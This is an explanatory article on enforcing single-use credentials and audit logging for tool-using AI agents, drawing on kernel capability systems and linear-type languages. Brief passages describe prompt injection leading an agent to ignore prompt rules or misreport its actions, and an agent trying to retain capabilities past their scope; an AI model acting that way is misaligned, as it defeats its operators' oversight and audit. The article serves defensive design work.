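# Single-use credentials and mandatory logging for tool-using AI agents: can the obligations be guaranteed?

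## Tool calls, single-use credentials and the duty to log

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model only produces text, so to send an e-mail, change a database or move money, it has to issue a tool call, which is a request to outside software. Operators commonly impose two controls on these calls. The first is a single-use credential, which the receiving system accepts once and then refuses. The second is mandatory logging, which requires every call to leave an audit record that people can consult later to find out what the agent did.

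The single-use and logging rules are easy to keep while everything works. But software crashes, connections drop, users change their minds halfway, and some actions cannot be undone. An agent can then use up its credential without making a payment, or make the payment without logging it.

### How a tool call runs

Suppose a user approves one transfer of 500 dollars to Bob. The transfer must happen at most once, and it must be recorded. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) use a transfer of the same size to study agents that repeat a request the user approved only once.

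The model has no direct access to the bank. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the usual arrangement. The developer lists the available operations and the inputs each one takes. The model emits a structured request, the developer's code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation, where the model reads it and either requests another tool or finishes. (For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the code.) According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a request contains a unique identifier, the name of the tool, and the inputs, which here would be an amount, a payee and an account. The identifier is used to match the result to the request. Each request gets its own identifier, so a model that requests the same transfer twice produces two.

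Nothing in this loop stops a bad request. That job falls to an enforcement point, a component outside the model that every tool call must pass through and that can refuse it. *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (OASIS, 2017) divides the work into two roles, which one program can fill: a policy decision point evaluates the rules, and a policy enforcement point requests the decision and carries it out.

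Prohibitions on an agent need to be enforced outside the model. Developers often write them into the prompt, the text that instructs the model, but an attacker can plant text in a web page or document that the agent will read, and that text may lead the model to ignore them. Silverlock writes in *The Agent Access Model*, a design for controlling agents published by the network company Cloudflare, that "a boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." In this design, the enforcement point freezes the complete request, including the recipient, and executes exactly the version it checked. Otherwise, a check on a payment to Bob could let through a payment to somebody else.

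A person may also review a call before it runs. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets the model choose the tool and recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call. In the case of the 500-dollar transfer, the human has already given approval, and the remaining task is to ensure that it is used only once. When nothing goes wrong, the model proposes the transfer, the enforcement point checks it and consumes the credential, the payment service moves the money and sends a reply, and the enforcement point records the outcome.

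### Standing credentials, single use and capabilities

The simplest credential is a standing one, such as a key to the payment service that works until someone withdraws it. An agent that used the key to pay Bob 500 dollars can use it again to pay him another 500, or to pay a stranger. Organizations designed such keys for long-lived software like a payroll system, and as Silverlock points out, the keys tend to carry broad rights and seldom change. An agent may finish its task in minutes, but the key still works afterwards and remains in memory, logs or configuration settings, where whoever finds it can use it. Because agents work quickly, they can also do a lot of damage before alarms tuned to the pace of human work go off.

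A single-use credential removes most of that risk. After the transfer, a copy of the credential is useless, and a retry that carries it fails. Someone who copies it before the transfer can still use it, unless the issuer has also tied it to a secret that only the rightful sender holds.

Making credentials single-use does not limit how many there are. In a scenario that Xu and colleagues describe, an agent makes a payment with one token, the acknowledgement is lost, and the agent asks again. An issuer that tracks only the first token then issues a second. Bob ends up with 1,000 dollars, even though each token was used only once.

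Many designs for single use build on an older idea, the capability. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder define it as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter may access the object named in the ticket. They contrast it with the access-control list, which records who may access a given object. In *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), Miller, Yee and Shapiro distinguish the two by the direction of their references. A list is kept with the resource and names users, while a capability is kept by its holder and both identifies the resource and grants the right to use it. Under a list, the payment service looks for the agent's name beside the account, and the agent has to say separately which account it means. Under a capability, the agent presents a token that stands for "500 dollars from this account to Bob" and doesn't have to name anything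 else.

Single use fits the second design more naturally because a token can be used up, whereas a list entry describes a lasting relation between a user and an account, and somebody would have to edit the list after every payment. However, the issuer cannot take a capability back from its holder. Miller and colleagues explain the standard workaround, in which the issuer gives out access to a forwarder that passes messages on to the resource, and keeps the ability to shut the forwarder off. The holder then still has the capability but can no longer use it to reach the resource. A forwarder that shut itself off after the first message would amount to a single-use capability.

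### Obligations and records

Logging is a different kind of rule, because it demands an act where the credential only forbids one. The access-control literature calls such a demand an obligation, something that becomes due because the system permitted or took an action. In the definition from OASIS it is an operation that the enforcement point should perform together with enforcing a decision. A policy might permit the transfer to Bob and oblige the enforcement point to write an audit record of it. (Which rules of this sort a monitor can enforce at all is a question with a theory of its own.)

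A system can write an audit record before or after it acts. An intent record describes a planned attempt, such as "about to send 500 dollars to Bob under credential 81". An outcome record contains the result, such as "payment service confirmed the transfer at 14:02". Neither can replace the other, because a payment described in an intent record may never go out, and the system may crash before writing the outcome record. Systems differ in whether they log first or act first.

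An attacker who can steer a model's actions through the text it reads can steer its account of those actions the same way, so Silverlock recommends that the control points around the model produce the log, with the model's own reports as a supplement at most. A useful entry identifies the task, the person who started it, the operation, the policy decision and the outcome. The log misses traffic that bypasses the control points and any call during which logging fails.

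### Three counts: at most once, at least once, exactly once

The credential must work at most once, while the record must exist at least once. An auditor can strike out a duplicate record, but a missing one breaks the rule. People often want a stronger guarantee for the effect itself, that it happens exactly once. For example, the user wants Bob to get his money, but not to get it twice.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines safety and liveness precisely. It treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such runs. If a run violates a safety property, some finite opening stretch of it already rules out every continuation that would satisfy the property. "Bob never receives a second transfer" is a safety property, because nothing that happens after a second transfer can undo the violation. For a liveness property, every finite opening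 stretch has some continuation that satisfies it. "Every transfer eventually gets an outcome record" is a liveness property, so an auditor who finds no record on Tuesday has not proved a breach, because the record could appear on Wednesday. If the record is due within ten seconds, the duty becomes a safety property, because a record still missing after ten seconds proves a breach. "No call goes out before its intent record exists" is also a safety property. The paper also proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "exactly one payment" combines "never more than one payment" with "eventually one payment".

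Engineers met the three counts long before agents, in the remote procedure call, with which a program on one machine runs a procedure on another. Birrell and Nelson, in *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls*, described a package for this at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Lecturers at the University of Washington define the counts by what a caller may conclude from the reply:

| Promise | After a reply of success | After a reply of failure |
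|---|---|---|
| At least once | the operation ran once or more | it may have run, perhaps several times |
| At most once | the operation ran once | it may have run, but no more than once |
| Exactly once | the operation ran once | this reply never comes |

The last cell is the demanding one. A caller who may never hear "failed" has to keep trying for as long as it takes.

Retrying a request is safe only if the receiver can recognize the repeat. The caller therefore attaches an idempotency key, an identifier shared by all copies of a request, so that the receiver applies the request only once. If the payment service receives "transfer 500 dollars to Bob" twice with the key 81, it moves the money once and returns the first result both times. Both sides must be able to recover the key after a crash. Lecturers at Princeton University (2024) have the client write its pending calls to disk, so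 that it can repeat them under the same identifier, and have the server record completed results. A server that keeps its list of past requests only in memory loses the list when it restarts, and then accepts duplicates.

Problems remain when the effect happens outside the computer. In the Princeton example, a cash machine has to dispense 100 dollars and may crash around that moment. If it records the payout first, a crash can leave a record of money nobody received. If it pays first, a crash can leave the payout unrecorded, and a repeated request will pay again. A transfer between accounts is easier to handle because the payment service can store the transfer and its key in one indivisible database operation, though the caller still depends on the service to do so.

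### Four points at which the transfer can fail

We assume that the enforcement point keeps each credential's status in durable state, meaning data that survives a crash and is not reset when the agent is restored to an earlier point. A crash or broken connection can still happen at four stages, and an engineer investigating afterwards can learn something different from each.

1. Before the enforcement point consumes the credential. Bob has nothing. The engineer finds an unspent credential and can conclude that no call went out under it, provided that there is no way around the enforcement point.
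2. After consumption, but before the call reaches the payment service. Bob has nothing and the approval has bought nothing. The engineer finds a spent credential and no reply. The payment service has no trace of the transfer, though for a while this could also mean that the call is still on its way.
3. After the money has moved, but before the reply arrives. Bob has his 500 dollars. The engineer again finds a spent credential and no reply, and only the payment service's books show the transfer.
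4. After the reply, but before the outcome record. For a moment the enforcement point held the answer in memory. If the process dies, the answer goes with it and the engineer is back to a spent credential and nothing else. If only the log's storage failed, the answer is still there and a later attempt can write it down.

So after a crash, the caller may be unable to tell points 2, 3 and 4 apart, although Bob is unpaid at point 2 and paid at points 3 and 4. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) therefore keeps separate histories of what happened in the world and what the caller observed, which can be "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown". "Unknown" describes only the caller's knowledge, since the payment itself either took place or did not. In classical databases this uncertainty is temporary, because the participants run a recovery protocol that resolves it.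 An independent tool runs no such protocol, so the uncertainty lasts until the tool offers some way to resolve it, such as a status query. Meanwhile the caller must retry, assume success or send a refund, and any of these can be wrong.

If an intent record is written before the call goes out, a crash at point 3 or 4 leaves an open entry in the log for the transfer. An auditor can't tell from that entry whether Bob has the money, but can start investigating there. Without the record, the same crash leaves an account debited 500 dollars and nothing in the log about the payment.

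### Aborts, interruptions and effects that stay

These failures are all interruptions, which are unplanned stops such as a crash, a timeout or a lost connection. An abort is a deliberate decision to stop early, as when the user presses "cancel". Whoever aborts has time to void an unused credential and write a record, whereas a crash comes without warning.

An abort can still come too late. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a travel budget of 1,500 euros that books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel to save time. Both bookings succeed without malfunction, but their total exceeds the budget, so the workflow aborts. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable and stays booked.

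A compensation is a second action meant to offset the first, such as cancelling the hotel or refunding the transfer. It is also a tool call, so it needs its own credential and records, and it can fail at the same four points. Even if it succeeds, it may not restore the original state. If a supplier has already acted on an offer, withdrawing the offer does not undo what the supplier did. An effect is irreversible when no later action fully undoes it, and a reversible effect can become irreversible over time. For example, Bob might be willing to return a transfer on Monday, but the money may be unrecoverable once he has spent it.

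### The test for a system that promises both

Three questions apply to any system said to follow both rules. Does a credential stay invalid after its first use, even if the system restarts, is restored from backup or the agent repeats its request? Does a log record exist for every call, even one that stopped halfway? Who must be trusted for these guarantees to hold?

The third is easy to skip, because guarantees of this kind come with assumptions. Xu and colleagues assume, among other things, that nobody rolls storage back to an earlier state, that the tools are described correctly, and that each confirmation by the user has a stable identifier. Silverlock makes the guarantee conditional on there being no path around the controls, and on shared controls that fail closed, meaning they refuse the action when a check or a record cannot be completed. If its log is down, a system that fails closed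 withholds Bob's 500 dollars, so the setting will stay on only if the operator is willing to accept that.

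## Single-use rights in operating-system kernels: KeyKOS, Mach and seL4

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. It starts and stops programs and decides which of them may communicate. Some designers keep the kernel small and leave jobs such as storing files to ordinary programs, which send one another requests as messages. A program that receives a request needs a way to reply, and KeyKOS, Mach and seL4 all provide this as a capability that can be used only once.

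Suppose the payment service runs on the same machine as the enforcement point that controls the agent. The enforcement point sends it the request to transfer 500 dollars to Bob and waits. The payment service now has both a right and an obligation to reply. It is easy to stop it from replying twice, but harder to decide what should happen if it never replies.

### KeyKOS: any number of copies, one use

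Tymshare, a company that sold computing time, began work on KeyKOS in 1975 to let customers who distrusted one another share a machine. *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture* (Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues) dates the system's first production use to January 1983. KeyKOS programmers call a capability a key.

*KeyKOS Architecture* (Hardy, 1990) explains that when a program makes a call, the kernel suspends it and adds a resume key to its message. A program that invokes the resume key wakes the caller and delivers the answer. Otherwise the resume key behaves like any other key, so the payment service can store it, copy it or pass it to another program that will answer instead. As soon as a program invokes one copy, the kernel turns every other copy into a null key, which carries no authority.

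Because resume keys can be copied, a programmer could set a time limit on the payment service's answer. A go-between in front of the service would forward the request with one copy of the resume key and give another copy to a timer. (Hardy describes kernel objects that return a message at a set time.) If the timer goes off first, it wakes the enforcement point with the message "no answer after ten seconds", and the payment service's copy stops working. A late answer then reaches nobody, although the payment service may still have paid Bob.

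Without a timer, the enforcement point depends on someone using the key. The caller stays suspended until somebody invokes the key, and Hardy describes no message to the caller when the last copy disappears unused, so presumably it would wait forever. Bomberger and colleagues add that a waiting caller accepts no other messages, so another program could not notify it of the loss by message.

KeyKOS makes such losses rarer because programs survive power cuts and run until someone explicitly dismantles them. If the payment service hits an error, such as an illegal instruction, the kernel stops it and sends a message to its keeper, a supervising program that can repair, restart or end it. The kernel sends nothing to the client. The keeper also gets access to the failed program's keys through the message. A programmer could therefore write a keeper that finds the resume key and uses it to send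 the client an error, but the kernel doesn't require this.

### Mach: a reply or a notice

In Mach, a kernel developed at Carnegie Mellon University, programs communicate through ports. A port is a message queue that only one program, the holder of the receive right, can read. Other programs hold send rights. *Mach 3 Kernel Principles* (Loepere, 1992) also describes a send-once right, which lets its holder send one message and then disappears. The kernel makes a send-once right only from a receive right, so a program that needs a reply has the kernel make one for its own port and sends it with the request.

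The recipient can pass on a send-once right but cannot copy it. Jonathan Shapiro (2021), a co-author of the KeyKOS paper, called this behaviour "damned weird" in a mailing-list exchange. It does simplify the kernel's bookkeeping, because once the right is gone, no other copy can be used to send the reply.

If a send-once right disappears without being used, the kernel sends a message called a send-once notification to the port that was waiting for the reply. Loepere writes that the right "guarantees that a message will result from it."

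For the transfer to Bob, a successful call runs as follows. (Loepere (1992), in *Mach 3 Server Writer’s Guide*, works through a similar exchange in which a client asks a server for a balance.)

1. The enforcement point holds a send right to the payment service's port and the receive right to a port of its own. It sends "transfer 500 dollars to Bob", names its own port as the place for the reply, and waits.
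2. The kernel creates a send-once right to the reply port and puts the message, with the right inside, in the payment service's queue.
3. The payment service reads the message and thereby acquires the right.
4. It moves the money and sends "done" through the send-once right. The kernel accepts this message even if the reply port's queue is full.
5. The enforcement point reads the reply. The right no longer exists, so the payment service cannot send another.

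Now suppose that the payment service crashes. What the enforcement point receives depends on when:

- Before the payment service reads the request, its port dies with it. As GNU explains in the manual for its own version of Mach, the kernel then destroys the messages still in the queue and gives up the rights inside them. That includes the send-once right, so the kernel sends the notification.
- After the payment service has read the request but before it replies, the right is in the program's own table of rights. The kernel deletes that table when the program ends, and again sends the notification.
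- After the payment service has replied, the answer is already in the enforcement point's queue, and the crash does not affect it.

If the payment service abandons its duty to reply, the kernel thus sends the enforcement point a message. The message doesn't confirm the transfer, but it wakes the enforcement point, which can then warn the user, check the payment service's books, and write an outcome record such as "payment service ended without replying at 14:02, outcome unknown". In KeyKOS, an enforcement point whose resume key had vanished would still be waiting, and its log would contain nothing after the intent record.

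Mach's kernel follows the same rule when it holds a send-once right itself. A program can ask the kernel to report a later event, such as the loss of the last send right to a port, and supply a send-once right for the report. If someone deletes the port first, the event can no longer happen, and the program gets a send-once notification instead.

A server can also learn that a client has crashed. When the server reads a request, it can ask the kernel to notify it if the reply port dies. If the enforcement point crashed early enough, the payment service could find out and not make the transfer.

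### What the enforcement point can conclude

The kernel sends the same notification whether the payment service crashed before or after the transfer, so the notification does not show whether Bob has his money. According to Apple's manual page *do_mach_notify_send_once*, the message reports that a right "was in any way destroyed" and identifies the port concerned. Several send-once rights can lead to one port, so a program with several requests open should use a separate reply port for each to identify which one failed.

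The notification does not even prove that the server failed to reply, because in one obscure case the kernel sends it although the server has replied. Loepere describes a program that gives away its receive right at the moment it is reading a reply. The reply loses its connection with the port, so the kernel sends a notification to the port.

If a server keeps running but never replies, the kernel sends no notification, because the right still exists. A payment service stuck in a loop may therefore leave the enforcement point waiting indefinitely, and Loepere warns that an untrusted server can block its clients this way. His guarantee holds only if someone eventually uses or destroys the right. In Alpern and Schneider's terms, "no second reply" is a safety property that the kernel can enforce alone, while "some message eventually arrives" is a liveness property that also depends on the server.

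A client can protect itself by setting a time limit on its wait. In Mach, a timeout leaves the reply port open, so the payment service's answer can still arrive later and the enforcement point can log it. The timer arrangement in KeyKOS would have discarded that answer.

### A send-once right as credential and as logging duty

An engineer could use Mach's mechanism for the approval itself. The payment service would create a port for this one transfer, store "500 dollars to Bob" with it, and give the agent's software a send-once right to that port. The software could trigger the transfer once but could not change the amount or the payee. If the software exited without using the right, the payment service would receive a notification and could close the approval. This would not prevent a second transfer if the payment service created two rights for one approval, the same weakness that Xu and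 colleagues describe for single-use tokens.

Logging could work in a similar way. A program can pass an unused send-once right to another program, so the log could issue the reply right and have the enforcement point attach it to the request. The payment service's answer would then go to the log. For each transfer, the log would receive either an outcome or a notification that the right to report one was gone, unless the payment service hung, which would still leave the entry open. The log would also have to forward the answer to the enforcement point, which adds a step that can fail.

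### Reply capabilities in seL4

seL4 is a later small kernel, best known for a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. It also gives the receiver of a call a reply capability that works once, and newer versions use a separate reply object for this purpose. An engineer who wants to build an enforcement point on seL4 should check what happens to the waiting caller, in the version at hand, when someone deletes the capability. If the caller gets no message, single use still holds, but the engineer has to add a timer or a supervisor to detect the abandoned call.

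### Why a kernel can keep track

A Mach program refers to a right by a number, which the kernel looks up in a table belonging to that program. The right itself is never in the program's memory. Copying the number doesn't give another program the right, because the kernel would look it up in a different table. KeyKOS likewise prevents ordinary programs from accessing the contents of keys. A typical web token, by contrast, is a string of characters, and anyone who copies the string has the credential.

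Since the kernel holds the only authoritative copy of each right, it can void the right at the moment of use. In Mach, the kernel also cleans up after every program that ends, so it can immediately detect which replies will never come. An outside company that issues tokens to an agent cannot observe the agent's machine this way. The kernel checks each use as it happens, so it can enforce single use even on badly written programs. Some programming languages instead enforce single use by rejecting faulty code before it runs.

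All of this requires trusting the kernel. A kernel bug could duplicate a right or lose a notification, and programs would have no independent way to detect the error.

### Restarts and other machines

If a machine running Mach loses power, the enforcement point, the payment service and the kernel all stop together, so the kernel cannot send a notification and no program is running to read it. Ordinary memory in Mach does not survive a restart, so the enforcement point still needs an intent record on disk to restart from.

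KeyKOS recovers far more. Its kernel saves the state of the whole system, including running programs, every few minutes, and after a power cut it restores everything from the last checkpoint. At a trade show in 1990, its makers cut the power on demand, and the system was running again within 30 seconds of the power's return. But the kernel also restores resume keys that programs have used since the checkpoint, so they can be used again. Suppose the kernel takes a checkpoint at 14:00, while the payment service is about to pay Bob. The service sends the payment to an outside bank at 14:01, then uses its resume key to reply, and the power fails at 14:02. After the restart, the enforcement point is waiting again, the resume key works again, and the payment service sends the transfer a second time.

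The machine is internally consistent because the rollback returned both the caller and the key to their state at 14:00. The rollback did not change the bank's records, so Bob has 1,000 dollars.

The designers of KeyKOS knew that databases could not tolerate such a loss, so they let a program commit a page of data to disk immediately. The page then survives a restart from an older checkpoint. According to Shapiro, the kernel adds the new contents to the previous checkpoint, and in 50 years he and his colleagues found no credible use for this other than committing database transactions. The exception covers only pages of data, and KeyKOS stores its keys in a different kind of object. The payment service can therefore preserve a record that it has paid Bob, but not the fact that the resume key is spent, so it has to check its own record before paying. Even then, a crash between the payment and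 the commit leaves no record, so the service still needs an intent record and an idempotency key that the bank recognizes.

Mach's notification is also less reliable across a network. Each machine normally runs its own kernel with its own ports, and an ordinary program forwards messages between machines. If the payment service is on a second machine that loses power, the forwarding program on the first keeps running and still holds the send-once right. The local kernel sends no notification until the forwarding program stops waiting and drops the right, and that program cannot distinguish a dead machine from a slow connection. Enforcing single use across several machines therefore requires them to agree on which credentials are spent.

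## Programming languages that require a value to be used exactly once

A compiler translates source code into a form that a machine can execute. In programming languages that enforce single use, it also rejects code that could use certain values more than once or not at all. For the transfer to Bob, the compiler would check the code of the enforcement point, which holds the credential and writes the log. A compiler cannot check the language model this way, but it can check code that the model writes.

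### Linear, affine and relevant types

A type is a label on a value that determines what code may do with it. Most types put no limit on the number of uses, so a program may copy the number 500 into ten variables or never read it. Tov and Pucella (2011), in *A Theory of Substructural Types and Control*, distinguish four kinds of type by whether a program may copy a value and whether it may discard one:

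| Kind of type | May copy | May discard | Number of uses | In the transfer to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | yes | yes | any | the amount, 500 dollars |
| Affine | no | yes | at most once | the single-use credential |
| Relevant | yes | no | at least once | the duty to log |
| Linear | no | no | exactly once | a receipt that the program must log once |

An affine type suits the credential because the credential goes unused if the user cancels the payment. A relevant type suits the duty to log, which allows duplicate records. Few languages offer relevant types on their own, so the examples below make the receipt linear, which is slightly stricter than the duty requires. These types go back to linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987 and other researchers later used as a logic of authorization.

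*Linear Types and Exceptions*, an essay by the designer of Austral, a language with linear types, gives three simple rules for the compiler to check. A linear variable must appear exactly once in the part of the program where it exists, not counting the line that creates it. If one branch of an "if" uses it, every other branch must use it too. A loop may not use a linear variable created outside it, because each round would use the variable again. An affine type allows a value to go unused, which relaxes the first two rules but not the third. A loop that tries the transfer three times with the same credential therefore doesn't compile.

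The credential is still a string of characters, so the library that supplies it has to hide the string inside a type that prevents other code from reading it. Otherwise a programmer could copy the string and use it again without the compiler detecting the reuse.

### A receipt that must reach the log

Here is the transfer as a short program:

```
transfer : (Credential, Amount, Payee) -> Receipt
log      : Receipt -> Done

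receipt = transfer(credential, 500, "Bob")
log(receipt)
```

The first two lines declare the operations. `transfer` takes a credential, an amount and a payee, and returns a receipt. `log` takes the receipt and writes the outcome record. `Credential` is affine, so calling `transfer` a second time with the same credential causes an error at compile time, before the program runs. `Receipt` is linear, so deleting the last line also causes a compile-time error, because nothing then uses the receipt.

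Now somebody adds a line in the middle:

```
receipt = transfer(credential, 500, "Bob")
balance = fetchBalance()
log(receipt)
```

`fetchBalance` contacts the bank and raises an exception if the connection drops. An exception makes the program jump to a handler, a piece of code written for such failures, and skip everything in between. If the connection drops, the program goes wrong as follows:

1. `transfer` uses up the credential, moves the money and returns the receipt.
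2. `fetchBalance` loses the connection and raises an exception.
3. The program jumps to the nearest handler. The handler cannot log the receipt, because the variable exists only in the code that the program has just left.
4. `log` never runs. Bob has his 500 dollars and the log has no outcome record.

A compiler that only counts how many times a variable appears accepts this program, because `receipt` appears once after its creation. The outcome record is missing, as it would be after a crash between the payment service's reply and the writing of the record, but the enforcement point continues with its next task.

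Letting the handler use the receipt as well creates a different problem, because the receipt may then be used twice. The Austral essay gives the example of a program that closes a file, then raises an exception, and has a handler that closes the file again. A handler that logged every receipt would sometimes write a duplicate entry, which an auditor could tolerate, but a handler that could reuse every credential might pay Bob twice.

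### Why exceptions spare the credential but not the receipt

Tov and Pucella demonstrate the conflict with a function that divides each of two numbers by the other and reserves a piece of memory for each result. The memory is linear, so the program has to release it explicitly. With the inputs 0 and 5, the first division succeeds and the program reserves memory. The second division, 5 by 0, raises an exception, and no code can reach the first piece of memory to release it. They fix this by doing both divisions before reserving any memory. Similarly, the enforcement point could fetch the balance before it pays Bob, or after it has logged the receipt.

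Tov and Pucella's type system lets a compiler find such mistakes by labeling each expression with the exceptions it may raise. Raising an exception abandons the expression's continuation, which is everything the program still has to do after that expression. If the label isn't empty, the continuation may therefore hold only values that the program is allowed to discard. In the transfer program, `fetchBalance` can raise an exception while its continuation holds a linear receipt, so the compiler rejects the program. It accepts the reordered version. A rule that forbade all code from abandoning its continuation would reject both versions.

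An exception can abandon the rest of a computation but cannot run it twice. As Tov and Pucella point out, affine values, which may be used at most once, are therefore safe in a language with exceptions. Linear values, which must be used exactly once, and relevant values, which must be used at least once, are not. An exception inside the program won't cause a single-use credential to be used twice, but it can skip a required log entry, so guaranteeing logging needs extra mechanisms.

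Even the stricter compiler proves only that the code calls `log` with the receipt. If the disk is full and `log` fails, the receipt still counts as used under the type rules. `log` has to report the failure, and the calling code has to handle it.

### The flaw in Links

Some languages let a program run a continuation more than once, for example through an effect handler. An effect handler works like an exception handler, except that it receives the continuation as a function, which it can drop, call once, or call several times. Calling it several times is useful in programs that search through alternatives.

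Tang, Hillerström and colleagues (2023) found in *Soundly Handling Linearity* that this broke Links, a research language in which a communication channel has a linear type that fixes the order of its messages. In their example, a parent process must send its child a whole number and then a piece of text. The parent's code asks a handler to choose between two numbers, sends the chosen one, triggers a failure, and then sends the text and closes the channel. The code follows the protocol when read from top to bottom, so the compiler accepted it.

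The handler first resumes the parent with the choice 42, and the parent sends 42. The failure then abandons the rest of the parent's code. The handler resumes the parent again from the point of the choice, and this time the parent sends 84. The child has already received a number and is waiting for text, so it treats 84 as text and the program crashes with a memory error.

This resembles the KeyKOS machine that restarted from a checkpoint and paid Bob again. The parent returned to an earlier state, but the child did not. If the continuation had contained the transfer and its credential, running it again would have used the credential twice. Effect handlers can therefore break even the affine rule, which exceptions leave intact.

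Tang and colleagues' remedy is control-flow linearity, which tracks how many times a program may enter a stretch of code. Every operation that a handler can intercept is marked either linear or unlimited. The handler must resume the continuation exactly once for a linear operation, but may resume it any number of times, or never, for an unlimited one. Code that still holds a linear value for later use may perform only linear operations. An operation that might fail and never return cannot be marked linear, so it cannot appear between `transfer` and `log`.

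Tang and colleagues prove for a small model language that no linear value is lost or duplicated while a program runs. They built the check into Links, which now rejects the faulty program. Programmers have to add keywords wherever code handles linear values, and the marks are coarse. If a program asks for a choice both before and after closing a file, only the first request puts the file at risk, but both get the same mark. A second design in the paper infers the marks without keywords, but Tang and colleagues have not yet implemented it.

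### What other languages do with the receipt

Languages that track continuations prevent the failure by rejecting programs in which it could occur. Other languages allow for the possibility that something may fail after the transfer and provide somewhere for the receipt to go.

Austral has no exceptions. An operation that can fail returns either a result or an error, and the code has to deal with both:

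```
receipt = transfer(credential, 500, "Bob")
case fetchBalance() of
    Ok(balance) -> log(receipt)
    Error(e)    -> log(receipt)
```

Because a linear variable must appear in every branch, the compiler reports an error if a programmer forgets to write the log entry in the error branch. The drawback is that many operations can fail. Addition can overflow, division can have a zero divisor, and a program can look for the tenth item in a list of nine. If each returned a possible error, simple arithmetic would need many branches. The Austral essay describes a compromise in which such faults stop the whole program and only more ordinary errors, such as a lost connection, are returned as values. When a program stops, the operating system reclaims its memory and closes its files but does not write the missing audit record, so this compromise can leave an action unlogged.

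The essay also describes PacLang++, a language for processing network packets, in which an exception carries the program's live packets to the handler. This fits the duty to log unusually well, because a receipt carried this way would arrive as a linear value, and the compiler would require the handler to log it. However, PacLang++ rejects programs in which different exceptions start from places where different packets exist. The essay suggests making packets that might be missing optional, so that the handler has to check whether each is there.

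C++ and Rust use destructors, which are functions that the compiler attaches to a type and calls when a value of that type goes out of use. When an exception (or a panic, Rust's nearest equivalent) passes through a function, the program first runs the destructors of the values that the function still holds, which is called unwinding. A programmer could give `Receipt` a destructor that writes "transfer completed, normal logging skipped" with the details. *Linear effects, exceptions, and resource safety* (Congard, Munch-Maccagnoni and Douence, 2025) gives a mathematical model of this approach, in which every type has a default action for destroying its values.

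With destructors, though, the type becomes affine for the programmer. Someone who forgets the line `log(receipt)` gets no error, because the compiler inserts a call to the destructor instead. A destructor also returns nothing, so if its write to the log fails, it has no ordinary way to report the failure to the calling code, which then cannot fail closed.

Haskell leaves exception safety to libraries. *On linear types and exceptions* (Spiwack, 2020) explains that if the program uses a function's result exactly once, Haskell's linear types guarantee that the function uses its argument exactly once. If an exception prevents the program from using the result, the guarantee doesn't apply. Spiwack therefore wrote a library that tracks open resources and releases any that remain after an exception. A similar library could track open receipts and log them. Spiwack thinks exception safety belongs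 in such libraries rather than in the type system, which seems right for files and connections. For an audit, somebody has to review the library as well as the types.

In research on affine sessions, two programs communicate over a channel, and either may abandon the protocol early by cancelling its end. Instead of waiting forever, the other program then gets an error when it tries to use the channel, much as Mach sends a notice when a reply right disappears. If the log service were at the other end, it could record that a transfer's receipt would never arrive.

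### Why Rust does not promise that a destructor runs

Rust comes close to guaranteeing that every value's destructor will run, and for a while its developers relied on this. Before version 1.0, the standard library let a function start a thread, a second line of execution, that could read the function's data. The function might return and free that data while the thread was still reading it, so the library gave the function a guard, a value whose destructor waited for the thread to finish. The design assumed that the function could not return without running the guard's destructor.

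In April 2015, about a month before the release of version 1.0, Rust's developers realized that ordinary code could keep the guard's destructor from running. Rust has a shared container that counts the references to it and destroys its contents when the count reaches zero. If a programmer puts the guard in such a container and makes the container refer to itself, the count never reaches zero and the destructor never runs. The function returns anyway, and the thread reads memory that may by then hold something else. Rust code without the keyword `unsafe` is not supposed to be able to cause this kind of error.

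The developers chose to give up the assumption that destructors always run rather than restrict the containers, and they withdrew the thread function. `mem::forget` disposes of a value without running its destructor, and until then programmers could call it only in code marked `unsafe`. The developers lifted this restriction because ordinary code could already do the same thing with a circular reference.

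At the enforcement point, a `Receipt` with a destructor can therefore still be lost without a record, through a circular reference or a call to `mem::forget`. Destructors also don't run if the program calls `std::process::exit`, or if it panics when Rust is configured to stop the process rather than unwind. None of this affects the credential, because an affine type allows a program to discard a value without using it.

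Threads of this kind returned to Rust in 2022 with a different design. The programmer passes the library a block of code, and the library runs it and waits for the threads to finish before returning. The caller never holds a guard, so it cannot lose one. A payment library could similarly make the transfer, run the caller's block, and write the outcome record itself, whether the block succeeded or panicked.

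### TACIT: checking code that an agent writes

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of checking to agents. In the paper's system, TACIT, the agent writes short programs in Scala 3 instead of requesting tools one at a time, and a compiler checks each program before it runs. The programs can affect the outside world only through capabilities, which here are ordinary program variables that stand for a folder, a network connection or the like. The type of every value records which capabilities the value can reach.

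An agent that needs files asks for a folder and supplies a block of code. The library creates the capability, passes it to the block, and invalidates it when the block ends. The agent might try to keep access by returning a function that reads a file later. The compiler rejects the code because the function's type would have to refer to a capability that no longer exists outside the block.

Secrets are stored in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent may apply only pure functions to the contents. A pure function holds no capabilities, so it cannot write to a file or send a message. The result stays wrapped, and if the agent prints it, the user sees the text but the agent sees only asterisks.

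TACIT catches each exception and turns it into a value that represents the failure. It does not forbid exceptions because too many ordinary events cause them, such as dividing by zero or running out of memory. TACIT can wrap the failure value in `Classified` like any other, and the compiler prevents exceptions from carrying capabilities. This is meant to stop secrets from escaping in error messages. The same mechanism could be used for outcome records, since the surrounding code can continue running after a caught failure and write one.

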